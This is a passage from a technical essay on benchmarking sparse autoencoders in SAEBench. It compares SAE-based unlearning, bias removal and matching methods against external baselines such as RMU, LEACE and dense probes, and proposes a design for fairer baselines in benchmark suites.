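2. It ranks the remaining latents by how often they fire on the forget set and keeps the top 10 or 20.
3. Wherever one of these latents fires, it clamps the latent to −25, −50, −100 or −200.

This gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 settings. For each setting $s$, the code measures the model's accuracy $F(s)$ on the hazardous questions and $G(s)$ on questions about history, geography, computer science and human aging from MMLU, a general knowledge test. It uses only questions that the untouched model gets right in all 24 orders of the four options, so both accuracies start at 1, and guessing would give about 0.25. The result for the SAE is

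$$F^{*} = \min_{s\,:\,G(s) > 0.99} F(s)$$

or the most forgetting at almost no cost to general accuracy.

The test that decides which settings count has so few questions that one more wrong answer can disqualify a setting. The task comes from *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024), which had only 300 suitable MMLU questions for the chat version of Gemma-2-2B.

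The code also picks the best setting using the same questions it reports on, so the result is partly luck. If all 16 settings were equally good and chance moved each measured accuracy by a standard deviation of two points, the lowest of the 16 accuracies would be about 3.5 points too low on average, and the lowest of 280 would be about 5.7. In practice, the effect is smaller because results on the same questions tend to move together. But a larger search also finds settings that really are better. Neither effect matters much to the ranking when every SAE gets the same 16 settings. A rival method would be at a disadvantage against an SAE with 16 settings if it had only one, and at an advantage if it had hundreds.

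Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge for only one of the existing unlearning test sets. Results also depend heavily on the layer. Earlier layers work best, and SAEs at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B score near zero at every width. SAEBench's own SAEs for Gemma are at layer 12, but the comparisons with rival methods below use layer 3. A user who wants to remove knowledge can choose the layer, so a fair test of usefulness would use the best one.

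### The first comparison with finetuning

Farrell and colleagues compared clamping with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which finetunes the model's weights in three layers. With $h$ for the activations of the changed model and $h_0$ for those of the original, RMU minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

The first term pushes activations on forget-set text $x_f$ towards a large vector in a fixed direction $u$, so that later layers can't use them. The second keeps activations on retain-set text $x_r$ as they were. Farrell and colleagues tried three values each for $c$, $\alpha$ and the layer.

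On Gemma-2-2B, both methods reached similar levels of forgetting. Clamping lowered accuracy on the unrelated questions more than the other method did, but it raised the model's loss on web text less. The researchers concluded that either SAEs or the way of intervening would have to improve a lot before SAE-based unlearning could succeed.

One case study examines a latent in the older Gemma-2B that fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. A WMDP question asks why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people, and the model picks the right answer with a probability above 0.99. Setting the latent to zero changes nothing. Clamping it to about −20 makes the model give a particular wrong answer with the same confidence, and accuracy on the unrelated questions doesn't drop until the clamp goes below −30. The clamp changes the answer in 19 of the 24 possible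 orders of the options.

Clamping a latent to zero has no effect, but clamping it to a large negative value does, so clamping may work by adding a disruptive vector whenever the encoder detects biology. Farrell and colleagues tested this by keeping the encoder and clamping a random latent each time a chosen one fired. On Gemma-2-2B, clamping random latents caused much less forgetting, so the choice of direction matters in that model. On Gemma-2B, random latents worked as well as the chosen ones, so the SAE was useful only as a detector.

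The questions are also an imperfect measure of knowledge. Farrell and colleagues found that the longest option is correct in 42 percent of the WMDP biology questions. Of the 172 questions that Gemma-2B answers reliably, it gets 39 right in every order of the options even without seeing the question. The Gemma-2B model produced with RMU answered "A" 62 percent of the time, so some of its lower accuracy may come from an impaired ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

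### Clamping only on suspicious inputs

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, claim that SAEs outperform finetuning if the clamping depends on the whole input. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, ranks latents by the square of their activations. It keeps the 5 or 10 percent with the highest ratio of forget-set to retain-set values, and then takes the 10 to 30 of these that are strongest on the forget set. For an input $x$ it computes

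$$\rho(x) = \frac{\text{number of tokens on which a chosen latent fires}}{\text{number of tokens in } x}$$

If $\rho(x)$ exceeds its value on 95 percent of the retain-set passages, the method clamps all the chosen latents on every token. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged.

Muhamed and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Gemma-2-2B with a Gemma Scope SAE. Like SAEBench, they chose the settings that gave the lowest accuracy on hazardous questions with at least 99 percent on MMLU, so their results are close to an external comparison for SAEBench's metric. The search sizes below are products of the values they list. For the finetuning methods, they also varied which layers they updated.

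| Method | SAE | Biology accuracy (%) | Cybersecurity accuracy (%) | Settings searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Yes | 29.6 | 26.7 | 48 |
| Clamping, as in Farrell and colleagues | Yes | 59.2 | 52.7 | 150 |
| RMU | No | 50.0 | 88.0 | 280 |
| SCRUB | No | 95.0 | 97.8 | 72 |
| Negative preference optimization | No | 98.0 | 96.4 | 12 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | No | 99.4 | 98.9 | 36 |
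| Gradient ascent | No | 99.4 | 98.9 | 10 |

The guardrails lower the model's accuracy to near chance on both subjects. They beat RMU even though RMU was tried with several times as many settings. The last four methods, which also change the model's weights, removed almost none of the targeted knowledge. Two of them were tried with only 10 and 12 settings, so these results are weak evidence of what they could do with more tuning.

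SAEBench would probably underrate ordinary clamping too. Muhamed and colleagues got their best results with it on the biology questions by clamping five latents, while SAEBench tests only 10 and 20.

The larger problem is that the test doesn't measure damage to harmless knowledge of the same subject. The MMLU questions for the biology test include no biology, and for the cybersecurity test, Muhamed and colleagues replaced the computer science questions with biology ones. A method that removed all of a model's knowledge of biology or computing would therefore pass the corresponding test. In one variant, they chose 20 latents by searching Neuronpedia for "Biology". The descriptions of these latents mention general topics such as cell functions and genetics, yet this variant also outperformed RMU. It needs no forget set, which is an advantage of having an SAE, but Muhamed and colleagues chose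 its threshold from nine values using the test results.

They also ran a harder test, MUSE, in which the text to forget resembles the text to keep. One version uses BBC news articles for both, and the other uses the Harry Potter books and a fan encyclopedia about them. On the news articles, the guardrails cut the score for knowledge of the text to forget from 29.5 to 0.4, while the score for the text to keep fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. On Harry Potter, they cut the first score from 33.9 to 1.8 with no loss on the text to keep. RMU left most of the knowledge in place in both versions. The guardrails were less effective against word-for-word recall, which they reduced by about 44 percent, and their privacy leakage fell outside the target range.

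MUSE addresses part of the objection about neighbouring knowledge, but the competing methods were tuned less carefully there. Muhamed and colleagues used one learning rate for all of them and tuned only the length of training. The main text says they kept the last checkpoint before usefulness fell below 90 percent of its original level. The appendix says they kept the first checkpoint after that point, and the results match the appendix. One method, gradient difference, lost 71 percent of its usefulness on the news articles after two rounds of training, so the results show it only after it had passed the limit.

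### A gate without an SAE

The comparison includes no other method that checks the input first. In Muhamed and colleagues' ablation, strong clamping without this check, or gate, hurt MMLU accuracy, while adding the gate kept it above 99 percent with comparable or better forgetting. Their method of choosing latents helped less, lowering accuracy on the hazardous questions by an average of 8 percent at equal strength. Much of the improvement over earlier SAE methods therefore comes from detecting the subject of the input, which ordinary probes have generally done at least as well as SAE latents.

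A stronger baseline would use a dense probe as the gate, sending flagged inputs to a model modified with RMU and all other inputs to the original model. The user could then apply RMU much more aggressively without losing accuracy on MMLU. If this baseline matched the guardrails, gating would explain their advantage. If the guardrails still performed better, that would be good evidence for the SAE.

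The same gap affects the results on relearning, in which an attacker finetunes the model to recover what it has forgotten. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker works through a provider's interface and can't remove the SAE. They finetuned each model on the WMDP biology questions themselves for ten epochs:

- RMU alone gave way quickly and ended above the accuracy of an ordinary model after the same finetuning.
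- Guardrails added after the finetuning held better, but accuracy rose slowly with more epochs.
- Guardrails that were also active during the finetuning kept accuracy near guessing until about the seventh epoch.
- RMU with guardrails added afterwards stayed near guessing throughout.

At a tenth of the learning rate, accuracy hardly changed for any of them, including RMU. An attacker who has the model's weights can defeat the guardrails without finetuning, because switching off the SAE restores the original model. Farrell and colleagues make the same point about clamping, which changes the output but leaves the knowledge in the weights. This type of unlearning is more like filtering than forgetting. That may be enough for a provider that controls access to its model, but the natural comparison for that use is with other filters.

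Research on SAE-based unlearning continues with *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026), which uses contrastive SAEs. The guardrail results so far suggest that a gated SAE can beat ungated finetuning on a small model.

### Removing a bias that nobody has labelled

The best early evidence that an SAE can be useful comes from bias removal. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT, the procedure behind SCR and TPP, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M activations, using a biased set like SCR's that contained only male professors and female nurses. They then tried to make it classify profession correctly regardless of gender, without further labels.

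Marks and colleagues estimated how strongly each SAE latent influenced the classifier and kept the 67 most important, drawn from SAEs throughout the model. A person looked at the texts and words connected with each one and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, for example because they promoted words associated with women. Marks and colleagues then set these 55 latents to zero. In a second version, they also retrained the classifier on the original biased data.

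The table gives accuracy in percent on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses. A classifier that ignores gender would score about 50 in the gender column. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession. The last column applies the SCR formula to the profession scores.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Share of gap closed |
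|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 0.69 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 0.86 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 1.00 |
| 55 neurons, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 0.44 |
| 55 latents, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 0.86 |
| Oracle, trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 1 |

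Concept bottleneck probing is a competing method that doesn't use an SAE. Someone chooses keywords for the task, in this case 20 words such as "hospital" and "dissertation". Each biography is represented by 20 numbers, which measure its similarity to the model's representation of each word, and a probe learns to predict profession from these numbers alone. Like SHIFT, the method needs no labels beyond those in the biased set. It trains a new probe, so the closest comparison is SHIFT with retraining, which scores about 10 points higher on profession and 21 points higher on the worst group.

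In this comparison, SAEs clearly outperformed another method that used the same labels. But the result comes from one pair of professions and one very small model, and the other method's score depends on a single list of keywords. SHIFT also took more human effort, because a person had to judge 67 latents.

The comparison with neurons is less even. Marks and colleagues couldn't run SHIFT on neurons because almost none of them made sense to a human reader, so they used gender labels to choose 55 neurons. Even with the labels, the neurons did worse. Giving both methods 55 units is fair in terms of the work of inspecting them by hand, but it puts neurons at a disadvantage in removing a bias, since a concept usually involves many more neurons than latents. In a grammar task from the same paper, fewer than 100 latents explained most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained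 half.

### What SAEBench kept

SCR replaces the human reviewer in SHIFT with a gender probe, so the metric is closer to the row for latents chosen with labels than to SHIFT. It keeps the biased classifier and the oracle as the two ends of the scale, whereas TPP has no oracle. The reported comparisons no longer include concept bottleneck probing or neurons, although the charts show principal components.

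Karvonen and colleagues likewise dropped the comparison with RMU from the unlearning task. They describe Farrell and colleagues' method in detail but give no RMU score to set beside those of the SAEs. They must have known about these comparisons, since Farrell, Lau, Conmy, Marks and Rager all helped write the SAEBench paper. Farrell and colleagues' result may be one basis for the paper's remark that other methods beat SAEs on several tasks.

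RAVEL kept a strong supervised method for comparison when it entered the suite, so not every evaluation lost its external baseline. But the suite's unlearning and SCR scores alone don't show that SAEs trailed finetuning in one of the original comparisons and beat a competing method in the other.

### Concept erasure as a rival

Marks and colleagues did not test LEACE or similar erasure methods because such methods need labelled data in which gender and profession are not perfectly correlated. In the biased set, every woman is a nurse, so a method that erased gender would erase profession too. SHIFT avoids this because a person can tell the two apart by reading what each latent responds to.

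SCR's gender probe can learn gender separately from profession only if someone supplies labelled examples that separate the two. SCR therefore drops the condition that such labels are unavailable, which makes LEACE a fair baseline.

The arithmetic of SCR shows what LEACE would add. Since the reconstruction is a sum over latents, the attribution scores $I(a)$ that SCR uses to choose latents add up to a simple total:

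$$\sum_a I(a) = P \cdot (\bar{x}_{\text{pos}} - \bar{x}_{\text{neg}})$$

Here $P$ is the gender probe's direction, and the two averages are taken over the SAE's reconstructions for each gender. The sum is the average gap in the probe's output between men and women. Setting 20 latents to zero removes 20 terms from the sum. LEACE instead makes the smallest change to the activations that gives both genders the same average. This reduces the gap to zero for every linear probe, including the biased profession probe.

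LEACE still might not win, because equal averages don't ensure that the biased probe classifies each biography correctly, and the erased direction may carry some information about profession. Neither paper gives a score for LEACE, so its SCR score is unknown.

It looks like another method could score much higher than SAEs on TPP. Chanin's Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.094 with 50 latents removed per class. If an erasure method lowered the dentist probe's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.50 and each other probe's accuracy by 0.05, the dentist class would contribute 0.40 to the average across classes.

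Even if LEACE beat SAEs on SCR, the original SHIFT result would still be valid. SHIFT worked without gender labels, and the reviewer did not need to know in advance that gender was the problem. SCR provides both the labels and the name of the bias, so it does not test the situation in which Marks and colleagues found an SAE most useful.

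## How to build external baselines into a benchmark suite

LEACE needs gender labels, so it is a fair baseline for SCR but not for SHIFT, because only in SCR is the user assumed to have those labels. Suite designers therefore have to decide which user each task represents before they choose its baselines.

The design below has four steps: stating each task as a user's goal, allowing methods without latents, giving all methods comparable resources, and showing every score beside the same kinds of reference. Most of these parts already exist in separate studies. AxBench, for example, scores the text a model generates, so it can compare prompting and finetuning with SAEs.

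### Start from the user's goal

A usable goal specifies the result the user wants, the data and access they have, and what they must not damage. The table gives such goals for SAEBench's tasks and for steering, which the suite lacks.

| Task | Goal | Method without an SAE | What the suite should score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Decide whether a text has a known property | Dense probe | Predictions |
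| SCR | Stop a classifier from using gender, given gender labels | LEACE | Edited activations |
| TPP | Remove one class and keep the others | LEACE, fitted to each class | Edited activations |
| RAVEL | Change one fact about a city and keep the rest | Distributed alignment search | Edited model |
| Unlearning | Stop a model from answering hazardous questions | RMU behind a dense-probe gate | Edited model |
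| Steering | Make a model write about a subject, or avoid it | Prompt or finetuning | Generated text |
| Automated interpretability | Learn what a part of the model responds to | Neurons, described in the same way | Predictions from the descriptions |
| Absorption, loss recovered | None; these are diagnostics | None | Same as now |

Narrowing the task can make a stronger baseline relevant. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs to find the same item in two formal systems, such as one theorem in two proof assistants or one disease in two medical vocabularies. It leaves out programs built for a single kind of system, such as BERTMap and LogMap, because they can't run on the other kinds. That is reasonable if the user wants one method for everything, but someone who only has to align two medical vocabularies would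 want to see LogMap in the comparison.

### Let methods without latents take part

The *SAE Bench* software runs on any object with an `encode()` function, a `decode()` function and a few configuration values. PCA fits this interface. Encoding multiplies the activation by the matrix of principal components, decoding multiplies by its transpose, and the mean activation serves as the bias. The residual stream fits too, because both functions can return their input.

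Some rivals can use the same interface. For a yes-or-no concept such as gender, LEACE subtracts a multiple of one direction $u$ from the activation, where a second vector $v$ determines the amount. It can therefore be written as a dictionary with a single latent:

$$h = v \cdot (x - \mu), \qquad \hat{x} = \mu + h\,u$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation. This "SAE" reconstructs almost nothing, but SCR computes the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$ before the intervention and adds it back afterwards. Setting the latent to zero then gives

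$$\mu + (x - \hat{x}) = x - h\,u$$

which is LEACE's edit. SCR's formula could therefore score LEACE without any change. TPP would need a small one. With one such latent for each of five classes, removing ten latents would erase all five, so the code would have to remove only the latent for the class in question.

Prompts and finetuned models have no latents, so they can't enter this way. A dense probe has a direction that could pass for a latent, but someone has to learn it from the task's labels, and an object that only encodes and decodes has no step for receiving them. The interface therefore needs a training step, in which the suite hands each method the task's training and validation data, followed by one of three kinds of submission:

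- a predictor, which takes a text and returns a score for the property;
- an activation editor, which takes an activation and returns a changed one;
- an edited model, which the suite questions in the same way as the original. This covers prompts, finetuning, steering and clamped latents.

SAEs would enter the benchmark through an adapter built from SAEBench's existing code. For sparse probing, the adapter would choose the k latents, fit the regression and return predictions. Existing SAE scores would stay valid because the calculation would not change.

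### Give every method the same resources

All methods should get the same labelled examples, split into the same training, validation and test sets. This applies whether a method uses the labels to train a probe, choose a latent or fit a mask. The suite should compare methods at several training set sizes, because an SAE's earlier training on unlabelled text might help most when labels are scarce.

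The layer should also be chosen separately for each method, using validation data and the same list of candidate layers. SAEBench's own SAEs cover only one layer per model, but the suite can also use Gemma Scope, which has SAEs for every layer of its models.

Tuning is harder to equalise, because ten hyperparameter settings may cover everything that matters for one method and hardly anything for another. It is more informative to report each method's best validation score after 1, 4, 16 and 64 settings. If a rival's score is still rising at 64, its final score is probably too low. Training length is also hard to equalise. On RAVEL, Karvonen and colleagues judged by eye when the supervised method had converged, but stopped training every SAE mask after two passes over the data. Both could instead use the same rule, such as stopping after two passes without improvement on validation data.

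Small implementation details can also affect results. According to the software's documentation, batch size can slightly change results when a mask must be trained. On RAVEL, adding the reconstruction error back often lowers the disentanglement score by about 0.02, more than five times the minimum reliable difference that Chanin found for that score.

The size of an intervention also needs a limit, because a large enough edit can achieve almost anything. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) measures size by how many dictionary entries an edit changes and by how far it moves the activation. The number of changed entries matters because, if activations are dense sums of random directions, someone can produce any edit by changing many of them. Distance also needs a limit, since otherwise someone could simply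 replace the activation with the desired one.

Neither measure works for a prompt or a finetuned model, which have no entries to count. To compare such different methods, the suite can limit side effects instead, as SAEBench's unlearning score does with its 99 percent limit on unrelated questions. A steering evaluation could likewise set a minimum for fluency and relevance. A single limit is somewhat arbitrary, so a plot of the intended effect against the side effects would be more informative.

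Finally, the suite should state the training cost next to the score. An SAE is expensive to train, but it can serve many concepts. If training it costs $C$, applying it to one concept costs $c_S$, and training the rival for one concept costs $c_R$, the SAE is cheaper overall once the number of concepts exceeds

$$K = \frac{C}{c_R - c_S}$$

Suppose the SAE takes 12 GPU-hours to train, finding a latent takes 0.02 hours per concept, and the baseline takes 0.10 hours per concept. The SAE then takes less total time above 150 concepts. For a user who downloads a public SAE, $C$ is close to zero. If the baseline takes less time per concept than the SAE, as a simple regression might, the SAE always takes more total time.

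### A dictionary built with labels

Makelov and colleagues also show how to get a ceiling that is similar enough to an SAE to compare the two directly. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences like "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom sent a letter to". The right answer is Anna, the name that occurs only once.

Makelov and colleagues described each sentence by three attributes: the name that occurs once, the name that occurs twice, and which of them comes first. They used these labels to compute a supervised dictionary, whose entries stand for values of the attributes. After checking that the dictionary did well on three tests, they used it as the standard for SAEs.

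The first test replaces activations with their reconstructions and measures how much of the model's preference for the right name remains. It also removes the reconstruction, keeping only the error and the average activation. If the dictionary contains the information the model uses for the task, this removal should reduce performance about as much as replacing the activation with its average. The average is a stricter baseline than zero, which the loss recovered metric uses, because an average activation is still fairly close to what the later layers normally receive.

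The second test edits an attribute, for instance by changing Anna to Maria. The code searches for a small set of dictionary entries to remove from the first sentence's activations or add from the second's. The aim is to reproduce the change in output caused by swapping in the second sentence's whole activation. The search runs separately for each sentence and ignores what the entries mean, so the test doesn't penalise an SAE for dividing names up in a way that no person would choose.

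The third test measures how closely the sentences that activate an entry match those that have some simple property. The result is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

The SAEs had interpretable latents for the task but gave less control over the model than the supervised dictionary did. SAEs trained only on sentences from the task could edit an attribute by changing fewer latents than SAEs trained on general web text, but both fell short of the supervised dictionary.

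The comparison also showed that when two attributes were present and one had a slightly larger magnitude, SAEs tended to learn only that one. They tended to split a yes-or-no attribute, such as the order of the names, into many latents without a clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced both defects in simple artificial models. An external reference can therefore help SAE designers as well as users, since it shows which part of a task an SAE has missed.

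The drawback of supervised dictionaries is that someone first has to find attributes that capture everything the model uses for the task, and then check that they do. Karvonen and colleagues note that this need for task-specific knowledge limits how far the method scales. A suite could probably include supervised dictionaries for a few well-understood tasks, but not for 113 probing datasets.

### Show four references beside every score

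A benchmark suite should report each SAE score alongside a control, a raw-basis baseline, a rival method and a ceiling, and note any of these that doesn't exist.

The control has to suit the metric. Sparse probing and automated interpretability need a random or frozen encoder, while SCR, TPP and RAVEL can use either of these or a shuffled decoder. Someone who claims that a new architecture learns better features should run the frozen controls described earlier. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends random starting directions that match the covariance of real activations for the Frozen Decoder, and uniformly random ones for the other two. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this choice changes the Frozen Encoder's RAVEL score from 0.400 with covariance-matched directions to 0.641 with uniform ones.

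The suite already has most of the raw-basis results. The main one to add is the trained RAVEL mask on residual-stream channels.

Scores for the SAE and the rival should be compared task by task. With $s_t$ and $r_t$ for their scores on task $t$, the suite would report the differences $d_t = s_t - r_t$ and the standard error of their average over $T$ tasks:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar{d}) = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(d_t)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

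Pairing helps because some tasks are hard for every method. Suppose both methods' scores vary across 35 tasks with a standard deviation of 0.10 and a correlation of 0.9. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.024 for the mean difference, but using the paired differences gives 0.008. A true gap of 0.02 is less than one standard error in the unpaired calculation but more than twice the standard error in the paired one. But SAEBench's 35 probing tasks come from only five datasets, so they aren't independent, and the real standard error is probably larger than 0.008.

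The suite should also retrain the SAE with several seeds, because repeating tasks doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. It should do the same for the rival if its training involves chance, and report the uncertainty across both tasks and seeds. It should also publish every $d_t$ and run the toolset test from the probing study to check whether a user would have known to choose the SAE on the tasks where it wins.

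### How the reference decides the verdict

Raw scores on different metrics are hard to compare, so it is tempting to put them on a common scale. With $s$ for the SAE's score, $r$ for a reference and $c$ for the ceiling,

$$N = \frac{s - r}{c - r}$$

A value of 0 means the SAE is no better than the reference, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling. SCR and loss recovered already have this form, and SCR uses the biased probe as its reference. Karvonen and colleagues write that the scaling allows fair comparison of SCR across classes and models, but this is true only if the reference is equally demanding in each case.

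The meaning of a RAVEL score depends heavily on the reference it is compared with. The BatchTopK SAE in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* scored 0.720, and the supervised method of Karvonen and colleagues gives a ceiling of 0.87.

| Reference | Its score | Normalised score of the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Mask that changes nothing | about 0.5 | 0.59 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.554 | 0.53 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.641 | 0.34 |
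| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.728 | −0.06 |

With the Frozen Encoder as the baseline, for example, the calculation is (0.720 − 0.641) / (0.87 − 0.641) = 0.079 / 0.229 = 0.34. The same SAE is more than halfway to the ceiling in one row (0.59) and has gained nothing in another (−0.06). All the rows are correct, but they use different baselines. The 0.59 compares editing with an SAE to not editing at all, while the −0.06 compares training the decoder freely to training it with every direction kept near its random start.

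No row shows that the SAE is useful. On RAVEL, the competing method's score is also the ceiling used for normalisation, so an SAE would need a normalised score above 1 to be worth using for this task.

These figures are only illustrations, because the ceiling and the other scores come from separate papers. They are also very uncertain. Across three seeds, the standard deviation was 0.049 for the trained SAE, 0.027 for the Frozen Encoder and 0.038 for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. If we treat the ceiling as exact, the 0.34 has a standard error of about 0.13, and its two-sided 95 percent interval includes zero. The −0.06 has a standard error of about 0.26.

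The second error is twice as large mainly because the denominator, the gap $c - r$ between ceiling and reference, is smaller. Dividing by this gap magnifies noise more as the reference approaches the ceiling. A suite should therefore always print the raw scores, and leave out the normalised score when the gap is not much larger than the noise.

Normalising can also create differences between SAEs. The ranking stays the same if every SAE has the same reference and ceiling, but frozen controls differ between architectures. On RAVEL, the JumpReLU SAE scored 0.722, almost the same as the BatchTopK SAE, while the JumpReLU Frozen Encoder scored 0.623. The JumpReLU SAE's normalised score is 0.40, compared with 0.34 for the BatchTopK SAE, although the two edit facts equally well.

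### A comparison in which the best baseline changes

The study of symbolic matching is a good model for much of this design. To compare two items, Yang and colleagues encode each with an SAE and average its latent activations. They then give more weight to rare latents. If $f$ fires on $n_f$ of $M$ items, its weight is

$$\mathrm{idf}_f = \max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{M}{1 + n_f}\right)$$

so a latent that fires on everything counts for nothing. The candidate whose weighted list is most similar to the query's is the predicted match. None of this needs labelled pairs.

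The baselines use the same texts and token positions. The dense baseline compares the model's activations directly, and a stronger version first removes the direction along which they vary most. Text matching compares the written symbols without a language model. Yang and colleagues tried three text-matching methods and kept the best for each task. As a control, they used a random dictionary with the same width, sparsity and weighting.

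The table shows part of the results for Gemma-2-9B. The measure is mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right candidate always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Task | Text matching | Dense | Dense, main direction removed | Random dictionary | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems, Lean to Isabelle | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.926 | 0.865 | 0.961 |
| Theorems, Lean to Metamath | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.151 | 0.146 | 0.661 |
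| Theorems, Lean to HOL Light | 0.741 | 0.539 | 0.531 | 0.349 | 0.898 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.468 | 0.454 | 0.452 | 0.417 | 0.464 |
| Chinese to English terms | 0.230 | 0.650 | 0.760 | 0.533 | 0.754 |
| Two disease vocabularies | 0.779 | 0.701 | 0.732 | 0.692 | 0.817 |

The SAE beats the dense baseline on every task with this model, and by 0.45 on Lean to Metamath. But the dense baseline fails badly on that task, and plain text matching comes within 0.05 of the SAE. On Chinese terms, text matching is nearly useless and the improved dense baseline scores slightly higher than the SAE. A suite with only one of these baselines would have misled readers about at least one task.

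Yang and colleagues report 14 scores for each model. With Gemma, the SAE's median lead is about 0.10 over the dense baseline and about 0.03 over the best of the three baselines on each score, and it beats the best baseline on 11 of the 14. With Llama-3.1-8B, it beats the best baseline on seven scores, ties on two and loses on five. Picking the best baseline after seeing the results favours the baselines a little, and some of the gaps are too small to mean much. Even so, this is one of the better results for SAEs against methods that don't use SAEs, especially on theorems in unfamiliar notation.

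The random dictionary scored below the dense baseline on every task, so the SAE's learned latents matter. To check that the SAE's advantage didn't come from the rarity weighting alone, Yang and colleagues also applied a version of the weighting to the dense activations. The weighted activations did worse than the SAE on most tasks. They tested the differences with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample of test items and scores both methods on the same draw. With Gemma, every lead over the plain dense baseline was significant.

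### What it would cost

SAEBench's paper lists about 110 minutes of evaluation per SAE on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, before the addition of sae-probes. For 200 SAEs, that comes to

$$200 \times 110 \text{ minutes} = 22{,}000 \text{ minutes} \approx 367 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

A rival method doesn't depend on the SAE, so the suite has to run it only once for each model and layer. Suppose all the rivals together take ten times as long as evaluating one SAE, or about 18 hours. For one model and layer, this adds 5 percent to the total running time. SAEBench's own SAEs cover two models with one layer each, so the addition would be up to 10 percent, and less if the rivals run faster on the much smaller Pythia model. Trying several layers to choose one for each rival would multiply the added time, except for prompting and some kinds of finetuning, which don't depend on a layer.

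Ten times is more than some tasks need. The sparse probing test already stores the activations that a dense probe needs, so fitting the probes should take minutes. The whole RAVEL evaluation takes 45 minutes per SAE. The supervised method makes five times as many passes over the data as an SAE mask, so it needs under four hours if the time grows in proportion. For unlearning, tuning the finetuning methods would probably use most of the budget.

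The three frozen controls take much more compute, about 36 A100 hours per seed in total. Running three seeds for each of SAEBench's seven architectures would take 7 × 3 × 36 = 756 A100 hours for one layer at one sparsity. Suite maintainers could reasonably run the controls for one or two architectures and ask developers to supply them for new designs.

The calculation leaves out people's time. Tuning a finetuning method well takes expertise that SAE developers may not have, and they have little incentive to make competing methods perform well. The suite could reduce both problems by accepting rival methods from outsiders. Karvonen and colleagues already invite others to contribute new evaluations, and could naturally extend this by inviting them to beat the current rival method on a task.

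If time is limited, the best baselines to add first are the dense probe on all the probing tasks, LEACE on SCR, and the RAVEL mask on raw channels. All three take little time and compute, and they fill gaps in the suite's existing results.

### Objections

Some metrics, such as absorption, have no sensible external baseline. The suite should label them as diagnostics and leave the baseline column empty. But if people also use a metric as evidence that SAEs are good at something, as they do with sparse probing, the suite should include an external baseline for it even if it is labeled a diagnostic.

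A more serious worry is that strong baselines could discourage early work. Probes and finetuning have had years of refinement, and a new idea that loses its first comparison might still win later. In the symbolic matching study, the SAE without rarity weighting lost to the dense baseline in 15 of 18 comparisons and led by at most 0.012 in the other three, but the version with the weighting worked.

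This is a good argument against using the rival as a pass mark, for example by rejecting papers whose SAEs lose, but not against reporting the score. Designers can still compare SAEs with one another, and they can use the size of the gap with the rival to judge whether a change is bringing SAEs closer to practical use. In Yang and colleagues' case, the loss also revealed a problem worth fixing, which was that latents that fire on nearly everything were obscuring the informative ones.

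Baselines also go out of date. Yang and colleagues compared their method with two retrievers (models trained to find matching texts). Their method beat BGE-M3, from 2024, on 10 of 15 scores, but lost to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, from 2025, on 8, mainly in formal mathematics, where the newer retriever scored 0.97 to 0.99. Using only the older retriever would have made their method look better.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the newer retriever's training data may have included the theorems, since they have been public for years and its developers don't disclose all of that data. They concede that the same may be true of Gemma and its SAE. Suite designers can't determine this for every model, but they can include some test items written after the models' training cutoffs.

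External baselines go out of date, so the suite should date each one, save its predictions on each test item, and keep old baselines when it adds new ones. Anyone could then recompute the paired differences and normalised scores for old SAEs without running them again. The SAE Bench repository already keeps a fixed branch that reproduces the paper's results. The suite could likewise keep a frozen set of baselines for comparisons over time and a current set for deciding whether to use an SAE now.
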